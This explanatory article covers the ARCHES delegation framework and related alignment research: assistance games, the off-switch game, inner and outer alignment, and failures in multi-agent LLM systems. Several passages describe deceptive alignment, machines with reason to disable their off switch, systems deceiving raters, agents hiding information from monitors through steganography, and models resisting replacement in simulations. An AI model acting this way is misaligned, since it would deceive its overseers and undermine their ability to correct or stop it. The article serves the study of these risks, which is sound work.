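# Single and multiple delegation between people and AI systems: the multi/multi framing

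## Four kinds of delegation between people and AI systems

Delegation from people to artificial intelligence (AI) systems can be single/single, single/multi, multi/single or multi/multi. The first word refers to the number of people delegating, and the second to the number of AI systems. One person using one assistant program is a single/single case, while a city full of companies that each run their own programs is a multi/multi case. The labels are useful because a method that keeps one system helpful to one person may fail when either number grows, and because people discussing AI safety often have different numbers in mind without noticing.

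Andrew Critch, a mathematician and research scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, started using the labels in 2018, in a course he taught there on the safety of advanced AI. He recalled in a Future of Life Institute interview, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, that his students kept equivocating about which scenario they meant. Critch and David Krueger, who worked at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, then set out the labels in print in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020).

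### A report about human survival

ARCHES covers one harm, human extinction, and the technical research that could make it less likely. Critch's employer, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), announced the report on 30 May 2020 in *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety"* (2020). CHAI described the report as an attempt to explain how 29 directions of AI research relate to that risk and to one another.

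Critch and Krueger's *ARCHES* (2020) does not argue that extinction is likely, nor does it rank its 29 research directions. Critch told the Future of Life Institute that he wanted the text to be worth reading both for someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and for someone who puts it at 30%. He called the document "a view rather than a plan", and his web page for it includes the warning that it is "very far from an authoritative or final statement".

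Much of the argument about extinction rests on the word "prepotent", an old word to which Critch and Krueger give a new technical meaning. They call an AI technology prepotent if, once in use, it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, farming and industry included, and no group of people then alive could stop or reverse the change, even if everyone in the group agreed to try. Steering the change in another direction does not count as stopping it. Critch's example of something that meets only the first condition is a robot that sells solar panels door to door, so cheaply that the world more or less gives up fossil fuels. That would upend geopolitics, but the robot is not prepotent because people could end the change by not answering the door.

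Prepotence requires less than superintelligence, which means being far smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. A virus needs no intelligence to kill a large animal; it only has to copy itself faster than the immune system can respond. A system with one outsized talent, such as copying itself or persuading governments, might likewise become unstoppable. "AI system" is also a loose term here, covering any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, whether or not they cooperate. A whole economy of machines could therefore be prepotent even if no single machine in it was, and even if nobody in particular had built it. So a report about extinction has to consider how many people and how many systems are involved.

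Most earlier work focused on one person and one AI system. Critch and Krueger compare ARCHES with five technical research agendas published between 2014 and 2018 and find that four do not directly address AI systems that serve several people. The exception, the 2015 agenda *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, touches on this in its section on law and ethics.

### One town's deliveries, four ways

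In ARCHES, delegation means that people hand responsibility for a task to one or more AI systems. Economists call the party who hands over a task the principal and the party who carries it out the agent. When a shop owner delegates to a driver, for example, the arrangement can go wrong because the driver has his own interests and knows things about the day's work that the owner cannot see. Critch and Krueger write "stakeholder" instead of "principal". They also avoid relying on the idea that an AI system is an agent, so that their arguments don't require a machine to have beliefs or a point of view.

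In the single/single case, for example, a baker in a small town has one AI system plan the morning deliveries for her one van. She asks for the shortest route but doesn't mention that she also wants the school's rolls to arrive before eight and her driver to get a break. The difficulty is that she has not managed to tell the system everything she wants.

She buys four more vans, each with its own on-board system, which makes this single/multi delegation. Even if each system individually follows her wishes perfectly, two vans can block each other in the alley behind the bakery, and the hospital can go without bread because two systems each calculated that the other van was nearer. She therefore has to divide the work and decide how much each system may decide on its own. Critch and Krueger make the general point that instructing several systems on one person's behalf takes more than instructing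 each separately, because the systems can interfere with one another's work.

In multi/single delegation, several people delegate to one system. Suppose the baker, a pharmacist and a grocer share a fleet of vans, and one system plans all the rounds. Only a few vans can leave before eight. The baker wants them for rolls and the pharmacist wants them for insulin, so even perfect obedience doesn't help until somebody decides whom the system should obey. The owners may also disagree about facts. If the grocer expects the river to flood the bridge road and the baker doesn't, they will judge the same schedule differently even when they want the same thing. Each owner also has a reason to exaggerate how urgent their own parcels are.

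In the multi/multi case, each shop runs its own vans with its own system. At half past seven, all the systems send vans down the High Street and block it. The systems all followed their owners' instructions, none of which was wrong. The baker cannot inspect or switch off the pharmacist's system, which belongs to him and holds his customers' addresses. The residents of the High Street cannot cross the road. They are affected parties, meaning people who bear the results of a delegation without having taken part in it.

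Two terms from economics help explain what is wrong with the traffic jam. Suppose the town has only two shops, and each can either send its vans out in the rush or spread them over the morning. If both rush, each delivers 20 parcels on time. If both spread their vans, each delivers 30. If only one rushes, it delivers 35 and the other delivers 15. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party can gain by changing only its own choice. Both shops rushing is an equilibrium, because a shop that switched alone to spreading would drop from 20 parcels to 15. Both shops spreading is not an equilibrium, because either could go from 30 to 35 by rushing.

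An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no one can gain without someone else losing. This rules out waste but doesn't guarantee fairness. The jam is not Pareto-optimal, because both shops would do better if both spread their vans. The outcome with 30 parcels each is Pareto-optimal. The lopsided outcome of 35 and 15 is too, because any change that helps the shop with 15 hurts the shop with 35.

### When a company is one person and a fleet is one machine

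The labels depend on how one counts, and Critch and Krueger give a rule for each side of the slash.

A "single human stakeholder" may be a person or an institution, provided the institution is organized and internally agreed enough that an AI system could model it as one human. The bakery can have forty employees and still count as one stakeholder, as long as its instructions are consistent. If the baker co-owns it with a brother who keeps reversing her instructions about Sundays, it counts as two. The paper describes when and how to treat an institution as a single stakeholder as an open research question.

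The test for whether machines count as one system or several is called operational separation. They are several if they run on physically or virtually separate computing units, with a great deal of communication inside each unit (between its sensors, its processors and the parts that act on the world) and comparatively little between units. If a single computer at the depot steers five vans from moment to moment, the vans are one system. They would be five systems if each had its own computer and only occasionally sent the others a short message.

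Treating the five vans as one system that serves the baker would be simpler, and may be good enough for some purposes. The authors argue against doing this as a general habit because it hides the problems that make single/multi delegation hard, namely how to divide responsibilities among the units and how to balance each unit's freedom against how well the group works. Both rules leave some borderline cases.

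### Why "delegation" and not "alignment"

Most researchers in the field would call the baker's first problem an alignment problem. An AI system is aligned with another party if it behaves according to that party's values or intentions. Critch and Krueger accept the term for one person and one system, where its meaning is at least somewhat clear, but they object that it becomes unclear as more people or systems are involved.

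They write that it is considerably less clear what it should mean to be aligned with several people at once. If a baker and a pharmacist both want the last van before eight, no schedule can satisfy both. Having several systems adds another ambiguity. In the traffic jam, each system serves its own owner faithfully, so one could call them all aligned, but one could equally say they are not, because the vans together serve nobody. The authors do not say whether alignment belongs to each pairing of owner and system or to the whole. They organize the report around delegation because its meaning extends more naturally to cases with several stakeholders. One can say that three shops have delegated to three systems before anyone has decided what a good result for the town would be.

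A neutral word for the arrangement provides no standard for judging it, so anyone who calls the jam a failure still has to say by whose standard. When Critch and Krueger need a standard, they return to the older vocabulary and call prepotent AI "misaligned" if humanity could not survive its deployment. They argue that people disagree about what would be good for everyone but nearly all agree that extinction would be bad, which makes "misaligned" less open to dispute than "aligned". Critch told the Future of Life Institute that "unsurvivable" was the better word, that drawing the line at extinction was a value judgment, and that the paper used "misaligned" because some of the test readers preferred it.

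"Delegation" has not clearly caught on as an alternative to "alignment", the common name for the whole field. *Delegation* (Remmelt, 2020), a topic page on the AI Alignment Forum (a discussion site for safety researchers), has a definition copied from ARCHES and lists only one post, though this is weak evidence of how widely the term is used.

### Comprehension, instruction and control

Within each case, Critch and Krueger sort research by three human abilities on which successful delegation depends.

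Comprehension is the ability to understand how an AI system works and what it will do. If the baker can tell before the vans leave that the system will skip the school whenever it rains, she comprehends it in the way that matters. Today, debugging tools and pictures of the inside of a neural network help people comprehend AI systems.

Instruction is the ability to convey to a system what it should do. It can take the form of typed commands, code, recorded data or feedback during training, and part of the skill is knowing which of these to use for which information.

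Control is the ability to keep or regain command of a situation when comprehension and instruction have failed. The baker calls the vans back and works from a paper list. The paper argues that even if pulling a plug counts as an instruction, with the laws of physics as its interpreter, it is still a special case because its purpose is to override all other channels of instruction.

In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch explains the distinction with a boss, Alice, and an employee, Bob. Comprehension moves information from Bob to Alice, instruction moves it from Alice to Bob, and control is Alice taking the job back. He says he may have left out other important abilities. He adds that the definitions get harder when Alice is a group, because it is unclear whether a committee understands a system once every member does, or whether the members must also be able to hold a productive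 meeting about it.

The table has twelve cells, one for each combination of the four cases and three abilities. Each cell gives the number of ARCHES research directions in it and an example, or lists all of them if there are only one or two.

| | Comprehension | Instruction | Control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single/single | 5, such as explaining a system's decisions | 3, such as learning a person's preferences | 4, such as safe shutdown | 12 |
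| Single/multi | 4, such as making messages between machines readable | 4, such as hierarchies of systems with people at every level | 0 | 8 |
| Multi/single | 1: keeping a committee's discussions private from the system it oversees | 3, such as finding plans that people with different beliefs can accept | 1: giving each party a hold on the running system | 5 |
| Multi/multi | 1: criteria for when outsiders should inspect an AI developer | 1: teaching systems to respect a social contract | 2: preventing unsafe modification of systems; finding roles in which machines do not displace people | 4 |

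Multi/multi delegation has the fewest of the 29 directions, with 4, while single/single has 12. These totals don't measure how much there is to do, because the authors list a direction that would help in several cells only under the earliest one. They expect understanding of single/single delegation to help with the two mixed cases and then with multi/multi, and they expect comprehension to help instruction and both to help control. Work on explaining a system's decisions is therefore listed in the first cell, although every other cell could draw on it. The authors also chose the 29 partly for variety, and they present the only multi/multi entry under instruction as one example of many new challenges.

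Multi/single comprehension has only one entry because, according to the paper, methods that help one person understand a system will mostly help several people too. The entry is about a committee that needs to discuss a system, and perhaps whether to shut it down, without the discussion affecting how the system behaves.

Critch and Krueger describe several problems in single/multi control but name no research direction for any of them, leaving that task to the reader and to future researchers. They think the problems are real and that methods for one system will not entirely solve them. For instance, it is unclear what it means to shut down a system that can first send a copy of its code to another. Shutting down several systems together can also cause harm that shutting down one would not. Stopping one of the baker's vans is safe enough, but stopping all five at once may leave the hospital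 without food.

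## One person and one system

Most alignment research studies single/single delegation. Critch and Krueger found this understandable, because the case is simpler to think about and getting a system to do what even one person wants is still hard in many domains. They called alignment in this sense the "first and simplest prerequisite" for safely bringing highly intelligent AI systems into society. One reader of ARCHES concluded in *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* that single/single delegation "essentially is the alignment problem". The reader had never seen anyone discussing alignment mention that one user and one system might be only a first step.

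The best-known ways of breaking alignment into smaller problems subdivide the single/single case, in which one person delegates to one AI system.

### Two ways to divide the problem

Developers train modern AI systems instead of writing out their behavior rule by rule. They choose a training goal, which is a formula for scoring what the system does, and run an algorithm that adjusts the system until it scores well. The formula may not match what the programmers intend, which is the outer alignment problem. The system may also come out of training with a different goal that happened to earn the same scores, which is the inner alignment problem. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) named both problems in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*.

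The baker who asked only for the shortest route has an outer alignment problem, because a planner that minimized distance perfectly would still not give her the route she wants.

To illustrate the inner problem, Hubinger and colleagues imagine a system that learns to find its way through mazes. The developers reward it for reaching a door, and every door in the training mazes is red. The goals "reach a door" and "reach something red" therefore earn identical scores, so training cannot favor one over the other. The developers then put the system in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors. It may go to a blue door, or it may navigate expertly to a red object. The second outcome is worrying because the system's skill has carried over to the new maze without the intended goal.

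The inner problem arises only for a system that itself searches for options that score well on a goal represented inside it. Hubinger and colleagues call such a system a mesa-optimizer. A bottle cap doesn't qualify, because it keeps water in through a person's good design and doesn't search for anything. Humans might qualify, with evolution as the training process. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, yet people pursue their own goals and sometimes decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues warn that this analogy won't hold up under intense scrutiny. They are especially concerned about deceptive alignment, in which a system models the training goal well enough to pursue it as a means to a different end. High scores in training would then be poor evidence of the system's goal.

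Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, instead defines alignment as "intent alignment", meaning that a system is trying to do what its user wants (AXRP podcast, 2021). He treats whether the system succeeds as a matter of competence. His *AI alignment landscape* (2019) had already divided the wider problem into alignment, competence and coping with the impacts of AI.

Outer and inner failures can both produce a system that isn't trying to do what its user wants, so both can be failures of intent. In a failure of competence, by contrast, the planner might aim to get the rolls to school on time but send the van over a bridge that flooded an hour ago. Better information would fix that mistake, but it would only make a planner with the wrong goal more effective at pursuing that goal.

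The boundary is blurry, though. Suppose the planner wrongly concludes from the baker's grumbling that she would rather not deliver on Mondays. This looks like a failure of competence, because the planner is trying to do what she wants but is mistaken about what that is. But if it is wrong enough about her wishes, acting on that mistake looks much the same as pursuing some other goal, and the definition doesn't specify how large the error must be.

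Both divisions presuppose a single set of wishes to match. Hubinger and colleagues measure outer alignment against "the intended goal of the programmers", which is one goal however many programmers there are. Christiano's stock example of misalignment, a system that wants paperclips while "humanity wants human flourishing", also treats humanity as one party with one wish.

### A game in which only the person knows the goal

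*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the single/single case a mathematical form, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. The two players are a person and a machine. The game begins with a random starting situation and a random value for θ (theta), which stands for what the person cares about. Only the person sees θ, but both players know how probable each possible value is.

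The game then proceeds in rounds. In each round, both players see the current state of the world, choose their actions, and see what the other did. They receive the same reward, which depends on the state, both actions and θ. The world then moves to a new state before the next round.

The machine therefore has to maximize a quantity that depends on θ, which it cannot observe. The person's actions are evidence about θ, so the machine can do better by learning from them, and the person can do better by making them informative. This means designers don't have to program in teaching or learning as a separate goal.

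Assistance games differ from older methods of inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches someone act and infers the goal behind the behavior. A machine that adopted the goals it inferred might watch a person make her morning coffee and then try to get coffee for itself. In an assistance game, the machine's aim is always the person's reward, so it would try to get coffee for her. The older methods also assume that the person does her task efficiently, as if nobody were watching. Making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach the task, because it doesn't show where the spare supplies are or what to do when something goes wrong.

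Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an example with paperclips and staples to show how a person can benefit from teaching a machine what she values. The person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The machine sees her choice and then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so that she slightly prefers staples. If she considers only her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The machine infers that she likes staples and makes 90 more, worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 1.00, which is 0.02 less, but the machine infers that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, which brings the total to 51, about 4 more than before.

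The paper also reports a simulation in which a program played the person and steered a robot around a grid while a learning algorithm watched. Over 500 random sets of preferences, demonstrations designed to teach beat demonstrations that just collected the most reward on all three measures. This shows that a learner can benefit from instructive behavior, but not that real people would produce it.

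The game is also easier to solve than it might look. Problems in which several agents share one reward but each sees only part of the situation, formally called decentralized partially observable Markov decision processes (Dec-POMDPs), are in general extremely hard to compute. An assistance game is one of these, but its only private information is θ, which never changes. The machine can therefore play optimally by tracking only the current state and its probabilities for θ, which reduces the two-player problem to one with a single decision-maker. That problem may still be very hard. The reduction also assumes that the person and the machine can agree on a joint plan in advance, and the authors acknowledge that nobody can program a real person to follow one.

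### Why a machine might leave its off switch alone

A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether making the machine uncertain about its goal could remove that reason.

In their game, the machine has a possible action and moves first, with three options. It can act at once, bypassing the person. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer, which means announcing the action and waiting while the person decides whether to allow it or switch the machine off. The person knows what the action is worth to her, while the machine has only probabilities for that value and aims to maximize her benefit.

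Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off yields 0. If the machine defers to a person who never errs, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average, 4 more than acting at once.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general result that deferring to a person who never errs is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the machine is unsure whether the action is good or bad. Deferring helps because the person's decision carries information about the action. If lightning tripped the switch at random half the time, waiting would yield an average of only 1, compared with 2 for acting at once.

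People make mistakes, so suppose the person decides wrongly with probability e, whatever the action is worth. She then allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so deferring yields 6(1 − e) − 4e = 6 − 10e. This is more than the 2 from acting at once only if e is below 0.4.

The cutoff of 0.4 equals the probability that the action is bad, as it always does with these payoffs when the machine leans toward acting. Such a machine should defer exactly when the person's error rate is lower than its own estimated error rate. If it were 95% sure that the action was good, it should defer only to someone who errs less than 5% of the time, and if it were certain, only to someone who never errs. The safety of the arrangement therefore depends on the machine's confidence being justified, because a confidently mistaken machine will override a person who is right.

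A constant error rate is a simplification, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Under their formula, someone who makes the wrong decision 12% of the time with 10 points at stake would make it about 45% of the time with 1 point at stake. Sometimes overriding the person is plainly right. In their example, a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool alone, and it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

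A machine with too much doubt about its goal keeps asking and gets little done, so designers should not make machines as unsure as possible. For this reason, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the original result as calling for a "fine balance". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a machine produces the most value when its doubt matches the evidence it has, and that excess doubt reduces that value more when the machine has more actions to choose from. In their model, the person at the switch is also the only source of information about the goal. If there were other sources, the machine might have reason to disable the switch, learn what it needed elsewhere and then decide for itself.

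### Assistance games in 2025 and 2026

Developers usually train AI assistants with methods other than assistance games, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a system's answers and training pushes the system toward answers that rate highly. *AssistanceZero* (2025) argues that this gives a system little reason to remain uncertain about what its user wants. Raters judge one reply at a time, which discourages clarifying questions and hedging. A system can also sometimes get good ratings by deceiving the rater. Deception gains nothing in an assistance game, because the score depends on what the person really wants.

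The off-switch argument depends on a kind of uncertainty that RLHF does not encourage, so it offers little assurance about a system trained with RLHF. Such a system may still accept correction, but for other reasons.

Assistance games are difficult to scale partly because the machine needs a model of how people behave. *AssistanceZero* addresses this in the video game Minecraft, where an assistant helps a person construct a building without knowing beforehand what it should look like. A neural network predicts the rewards and the person's next actions, and a search procedure uses these predictions to plan.

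*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (July 2026) still has one human and one robot. In its running example, they take turns placing blocks, and the robot must infer which of two Tetris shapes the human is aiming for. Running examples are kept simple for clarity, so the small size of this one is little evidence of the method's limits. But even with two goals, the robot can't interpret a single move without assuming something about how the human plays in general. A block placed on the side is strong evidence for one shape only if a human aiming for the other would probably have placed it on top. If the robot's assumption about the human is wrong, it can draw false conclusions about the goal from accurate observations.

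### Adding a second person or a second machine

The off-switch result assumes that one person with one set of interests faces one machine. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list "adding a second human" among the complications they leave to future work. They also suggest in passing that their two players could, at the extreme, stand for all of humanity and all AI systems, but that reading works only if humanity has a single set of interests and all the AI systems act as one.

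The shared reward fails when there is a second person. Suppose an action is worth +10 to the baker and −10 to the pharmacist because it gives the baker the last early van. If the pharmacist presses the switch, the machine learns that the action is bad for the pharmacist. It can't conclude that stopping was right, because there is no longer a single reward that is either positive or negative. Even perfect knowledge of both people's wishes would not supply one. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a possible extension in which the machine maximizes the collective benefit of people with competing aims, but somebody would have to decide how to combine those aims.

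With a second machine, the reward is still shared, because the baker has one set of wishes and both machines can serve it. But θ is no longer the only private information. If two vans each have their own cameras, each has a history of observations the other hasn't seen. The simplification that made the assistance game manageable no longer applies, and the problem becomes a general Dec-POMDP, which is much harder to solve.

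The payoffs in the off-switch game change as well. Pressing the switch was worth 0 because nothing happened afterwards. If the baker stops one van while the other keeps driving, the result depends on what the other van does. Even if she is right that the first van was about to make a mistake, stopping it may make things worse, for instance if it stops in the alley that the second van is about to enter.

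## One person and many systems

Suppose two of the baker's vans, each driven by its own AI system, meet in a narrow lane. They can pass if both keep left or both keep right, and otherwise they block each other. Passing scores 1 and blocking scores 0. Both systems have exactly the baker's goal, and neither has any reason to mislead the other, but the goal doesn't favor left or right. If each system flips its own coin to pick a side, they match half the time, for an average score of 0.5.

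If one van picks a side by flipping a fair coin, the other averages 0.5 whatever it does. When both flip coins, neither can do better by changing its own choice alone, so this is an equilibrium, even though they would score 1 if both kept left. Someone who examined either system by itself would therefore find nothing to correct.

The baker can solve this with one instruction to keep left, provided she thinks of it and both systems receive it. Critch and Krueger call a rule like this a norm, meaning a constraint on each unit that keeps the whole group working. The standard theory of rational choice describes a single decision-maker with beliefs and values. Critch and Krueger ask for a comparable theory of a group that serves one goal. That theory would also have to cover norms and messages.

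Running the same program in both vans would also work here, because two identical programs that always take the first option on the list will always match. Using identical programs makes other tasks harder, though. If the hospital needs exactly one van, and all five run the same program on the same information, either all five go or none do. If each van instead decides independently at random, with the same probability of going, the best probability is 1/5, and exactly one van then turns up 41% of the time. The baker could instead add a coordinator, a unit that only exchanges messages with the others.

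### Planning when each machine sees something different

Meeting in a lane involves one decision and nothing to observe. On a real round, each van makes many decisions and sees only its own streets. The standard model for this is the Dec-POMDP, which has these parts:

- a set of agents, here the vans;
- a set of states, such as where the vans are and which roads are open;
- a set of actions for each agent;
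- the probability of each next state, given the current state and what all the agents do;
- a set of observations for each agent, and the probability of each combination of observations;
- one reward, which depends on the state and everyone's actions and which all the agents share.

A plan for one van, which researchers call a local policy, gives an action for every sequence of observations the van might have made. The task is to find the combination of local policies with the highest expected total reward over a fixed number of steps. A planner may choose all the policies centrally and in advance, but each van must then act only on its own observations.

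The number of possible plans grows very fast with the number of choices. Suppose a van's camera reports "clear" or "blocked" before each choice between two streets. Over three choices there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible sequences of reports, and a plan picks a street for each one, so the van has 2^14 = 16,384 possible plans. Two vans have about 268 million pairs of plans. Over five choices, each van alone has about 4.6 quintillion plans.

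A single machine has just as many plans, but it can summarize everything it has seen as a set of probabilities, like the machine in an assistance game. A group of agents generally has no such summary, as *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) explains. The best street for one van depends on where the other van will go, which depends on what the other van has seen. Each van therefore has to consider what the other might have seen as well as the state of the roads.

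*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) shows how much harder this makes the problem. (The 2013 date is for the online edition, and researchers usually cite the 2002 journal version.) The table compares the problem with those a single agent faces.

| Problem | Who sees what | Complexity class | Time for an exact solution in the worst case |
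|---|---|---|---|
| Markov decision process (MDP) | One agent sees the whole state | P-complete | Polynomial |
| Partially observable MDP (POMDP) | One agent sees part of the situation | PSPACE-complete | Exponential with known methods |
| Dec-POMDP | Two or more agents each see a different part | NEXP-complete | Provably more than polynomial, and most likely doubly exponential |

Polynomial time grows like n² or n³ with problem size n, exponential time like 2^n, and doubly exponential time like 2^(2^n), which is already about 4.3 billion when n is 5. Adding a second agent moves the problem into a harder class, and it stays in that class with a third or fourth.

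The proof shows that the difficulty comes from each agent seeing only part of the problem. The game uses a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 squares, with rules about which tiles may lie next to each other. Forty coin flips pick two squares. Each agent sees only its own square and names a tile for it, and the pair loses a point if the two tiles break a rule. One machine that saw both squares could pick any two tiles that fit and ignore the rest of the grid. To be sure of not losing a point, two agents that cannot see each other's square must find a valid tiling of all 1,048,576 squares before the game and both memorize it.

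This result concerns exact solutions to the hardest cases. A baker could still run five vans well, because she needs only a good schedule, not the best possible one. Some restricted cases are also easier. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) considers groups whose combined observations reveal the whole state. If no agent's actions affect what another agent encounters or sees, the problem becomes NP-complete, which is easier but still hard. If the agents also have a single goal state to reach and every step carries the same penalty, it can be solved in polynomial time. Giving each van its own district moves the problem toward these easier cases, though the vans then can't help one another. Instant and free communication would simplify the problem more, because vans that shared every observation would amount to one machine.

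The theorem rules out an efficient general method for turning any group problem into a one-machine problem and solving that. Developers of learning systems usually look for good behavior by trial and error instead of computing the best plan. They can train the machines together and then run them separately, or let each machine learn on its own. Critch and Krueger found in 2020 that no approach worked well everywhere. They also observed that a group that includes a person always counts as one whose members learn separately, because the process that trains the machines does not control the person's beliefs or behavior.

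### How groups of language models fail

Developers now build groups of large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce their own. One model may write code while another tests it. Mert Cemri and colleagues noticed that such groups often did little better on standard tests than simpler arrangements, and studied them in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). Because the agents in each group worked together on one task, the study is evidence about single/multi delegation.

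Cemri and colleagues collected more than 1,600 records of runs from seven software frameworks for building such groups. They read 150 records closely and identified 14 kinds of failure. Annotators agreed well when applying the categories, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *More Robust Multi-Agent Systems*, a news summary of an early version of the paper, sorts the 14 into three types. Five are failures of specification, such as an agent losing track of its role. Six occur between agents, such as withholding information or failing to ask for clarification. Three are failures of checking, such as finishing without making sure the group has reached its goal.

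The researchers also tried to repair two of the frameworks, using GPT-4o as the underlying model. Better prompts raised AG2's accuracy on math problems from 84.3% to 89%, and a new division of roles raised it to 88.8%. For ChatDev, better prompts raised accuracy on programming tasks from 89.6% to 90.3%, and a new division of roles raised it to 91.5%. Even the better repair left most errors in place, removing about 30% of AG2's and 18% of ChatDev's.

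These models are old by 2026 standards, and newer ones may fail less often, but similar failures still occur. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that estimated probabilities together. In one case, a correct minority view disappeared when the agents criticized one another's answers. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones settled on a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found real evidence. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies communication failures, but it draws only on discussions that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't show how often the same failures happen in discussions that reach the right one.

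### Messages, reports and machines that build machines

A person who wants to know what a group of machines is doing could start by reading their messages. Critch and Krueger suggest having someone check a message now and then during training, and penalizing the machines heavily if she can't understand it. This could reward messages that satisfy her even if she has misunderstood them. Machines can also hide information in ordinary-looking messages, which is called steganography.

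In a large group nobody can read everything, so they also propose a hierarchy of reports, like a company's. If each manager, human or machine, reads reports from ten units, three levels of managers can cover a thousand units. But the person at the top depends on summaries of summaries. If each level passes on a warning 90% of the time, it gets through all three only 73% of the time. A report may also give a plausible justification that doesn't match what happened.

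Units at the bottom could also send questions upward when they are unsure. Critch and Krueger would prefer people at most levels to answer them, partly because existing laws can assign responsibility within hierarchies. They acknowledge that a company might leave people out to work faster or avoid accountability.

Another problem arises when systems create other systems. Suppose the baker's dispatch system writes a small program for Sunday orders and instructs it to keep the queue short, which the program does by rejecting orders. The dispatch system may be trying to serve the baker, but the program is not serving her. Critch and Krueger say that a system has a heritable purpose to the extent that its own actions and the combined actions of its descendants serve that purpose. Its descendants include its creations and everything they go on to create. They count even if the system produced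 them by accident, or because somebody used it as a tool.

A developer could try to build systems that never create descendants, but would need to define what counts as creating one. Most theoretical models give a machine fixed channels for input and output, but a real machine can change its surroundings in ways these models leave out. For instance, it is unclear whether a system that saves a script for another program to run has created a descendant.

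The alternative is to show that a system will pass its purpose on to its successors. Researchers have tried to do this with formal logic but have run into problems of self-reference, because a system that relies on proofs has trouble proving that an equally powerful successor reasons reliably. A successful method would also be dangerous, because it could probably pass on harmful purposes as well as "protect humanity".

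### Rewarding a team

The vans in the narrow lane shared the baker's goal, but members of a team may have interests of their own. Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) studies workers who produce something together when nobody can see how hard each of them works. In economics, moral hazard is the temptation to do less, or something else, when others can't observe it.

Suppose two partners run a delivery business. An hour of work by either one adds 20 to the takings, and that partner needs at least 12 to make the effort worthwhile, so both hours are worth working. If the partners split the takings equally, each gets only 10 for an hour of work and so stays at home. No other split works either. If both work and then one stops, the takings fall from 40 to 20. Nobody can tell who stopped, so the partners divide the 20 the same way in either case. To keep both working, each partner's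 share would have to fall by at least 12, a total of 24, but the two shares together fall by only 20.

Holmström proved more generally that, under these conditions, no rule for dividing the whole output among the team makes efficient effort an equilibrium. One remedy is an outsider who keeps the money when output falls short. For example, an owner could pay each worker 15 if the takings reach 40 and nothing otherwise. A worker who stops then saves 12 but loses 15. It is still an equilibrium for both workers to stay at home, because one person's hour alone earns no bonus.

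Much of this doesn't carry over to machines. A system whose only goal is the baker's has no private reason to limit its effort. Rewards in training are also numbers rather than money, so a developer can credit every unit with the full 20, as the shared reward in a Dec-POMDP does. This removes the reason to shirk, but it doesn't determine which side of the lane each of two vans should take.

The difficulty of seeing who did what carries over even though software can record every step, because people may still disagree about which step mattered. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that human experts disagreed about which step had caused a group of agents to fail. Language models gave similarly varied answers when researchers asked them repeatedly.

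The incentive problem returns if the units have goals of their own. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue that this is plausible enough to justify borrowing principal-agent theory from economics. In their example, an LLM that divides a task among other LLMs doesn't automatically see what they have read, can't easily interpret their internal workings, and usually doesn't see their reasoning. An agent with different goals could exploit this by misrepresenting itself before it gets the task (adverse selection) or by acting differently afterwards (moral hazard). They call the resulting gap between what the principal intended and what happened agency loss.

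In their worked example, a mine owner can't see whether his worker makes an effort. The worker finds either $2,000 or $500 of gold, and hard work raises the chance of the larger find from 1/3 to 2/3. A worker on a fixed wage shirks, so the owner can expect $1,000. A $100 bonus for the larger find gets the worker to try, which raises the owner's expected profit to about $1,433. Holmström's problem doesn't arise here because there is only one worker.

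A bonus also works only if the worker wants money. It is much less clear what could serve as a bonus for an LLM whose goals nobody knows. The evidence that LLMs have such goals comes largely from simulated settings, such as ones where a model learns that it is about to be replaced. Better monitoring and screening, which Rauba and colleagues also recommend, don't require knowing what would motivate a model.

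In February 2026, Zhu, Chen and colleagues proposed in *ALIGN* using competition to make several agents serve a principal better than one agent would. Three LLM agents each generate candidate answers to a math problem and submit one. Another LLM plays the principal and ranks the submissions. Each agent's score combines its rank with how consistently it produces the answer it submitted. Over up to 20 rounds, the agents shift toward answers that score well.

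Their theorem compares one agent that has a certain number of candidate answers with several agents that have the same number between them. It makes three assumptions:

- An agent never submits an answer if it has another that is at least as good for both itself and the principal, and better for one of them.
- All the agents generate equally many answers of similar quality.
- What the agents value is not negatively correlated with what the principal values.

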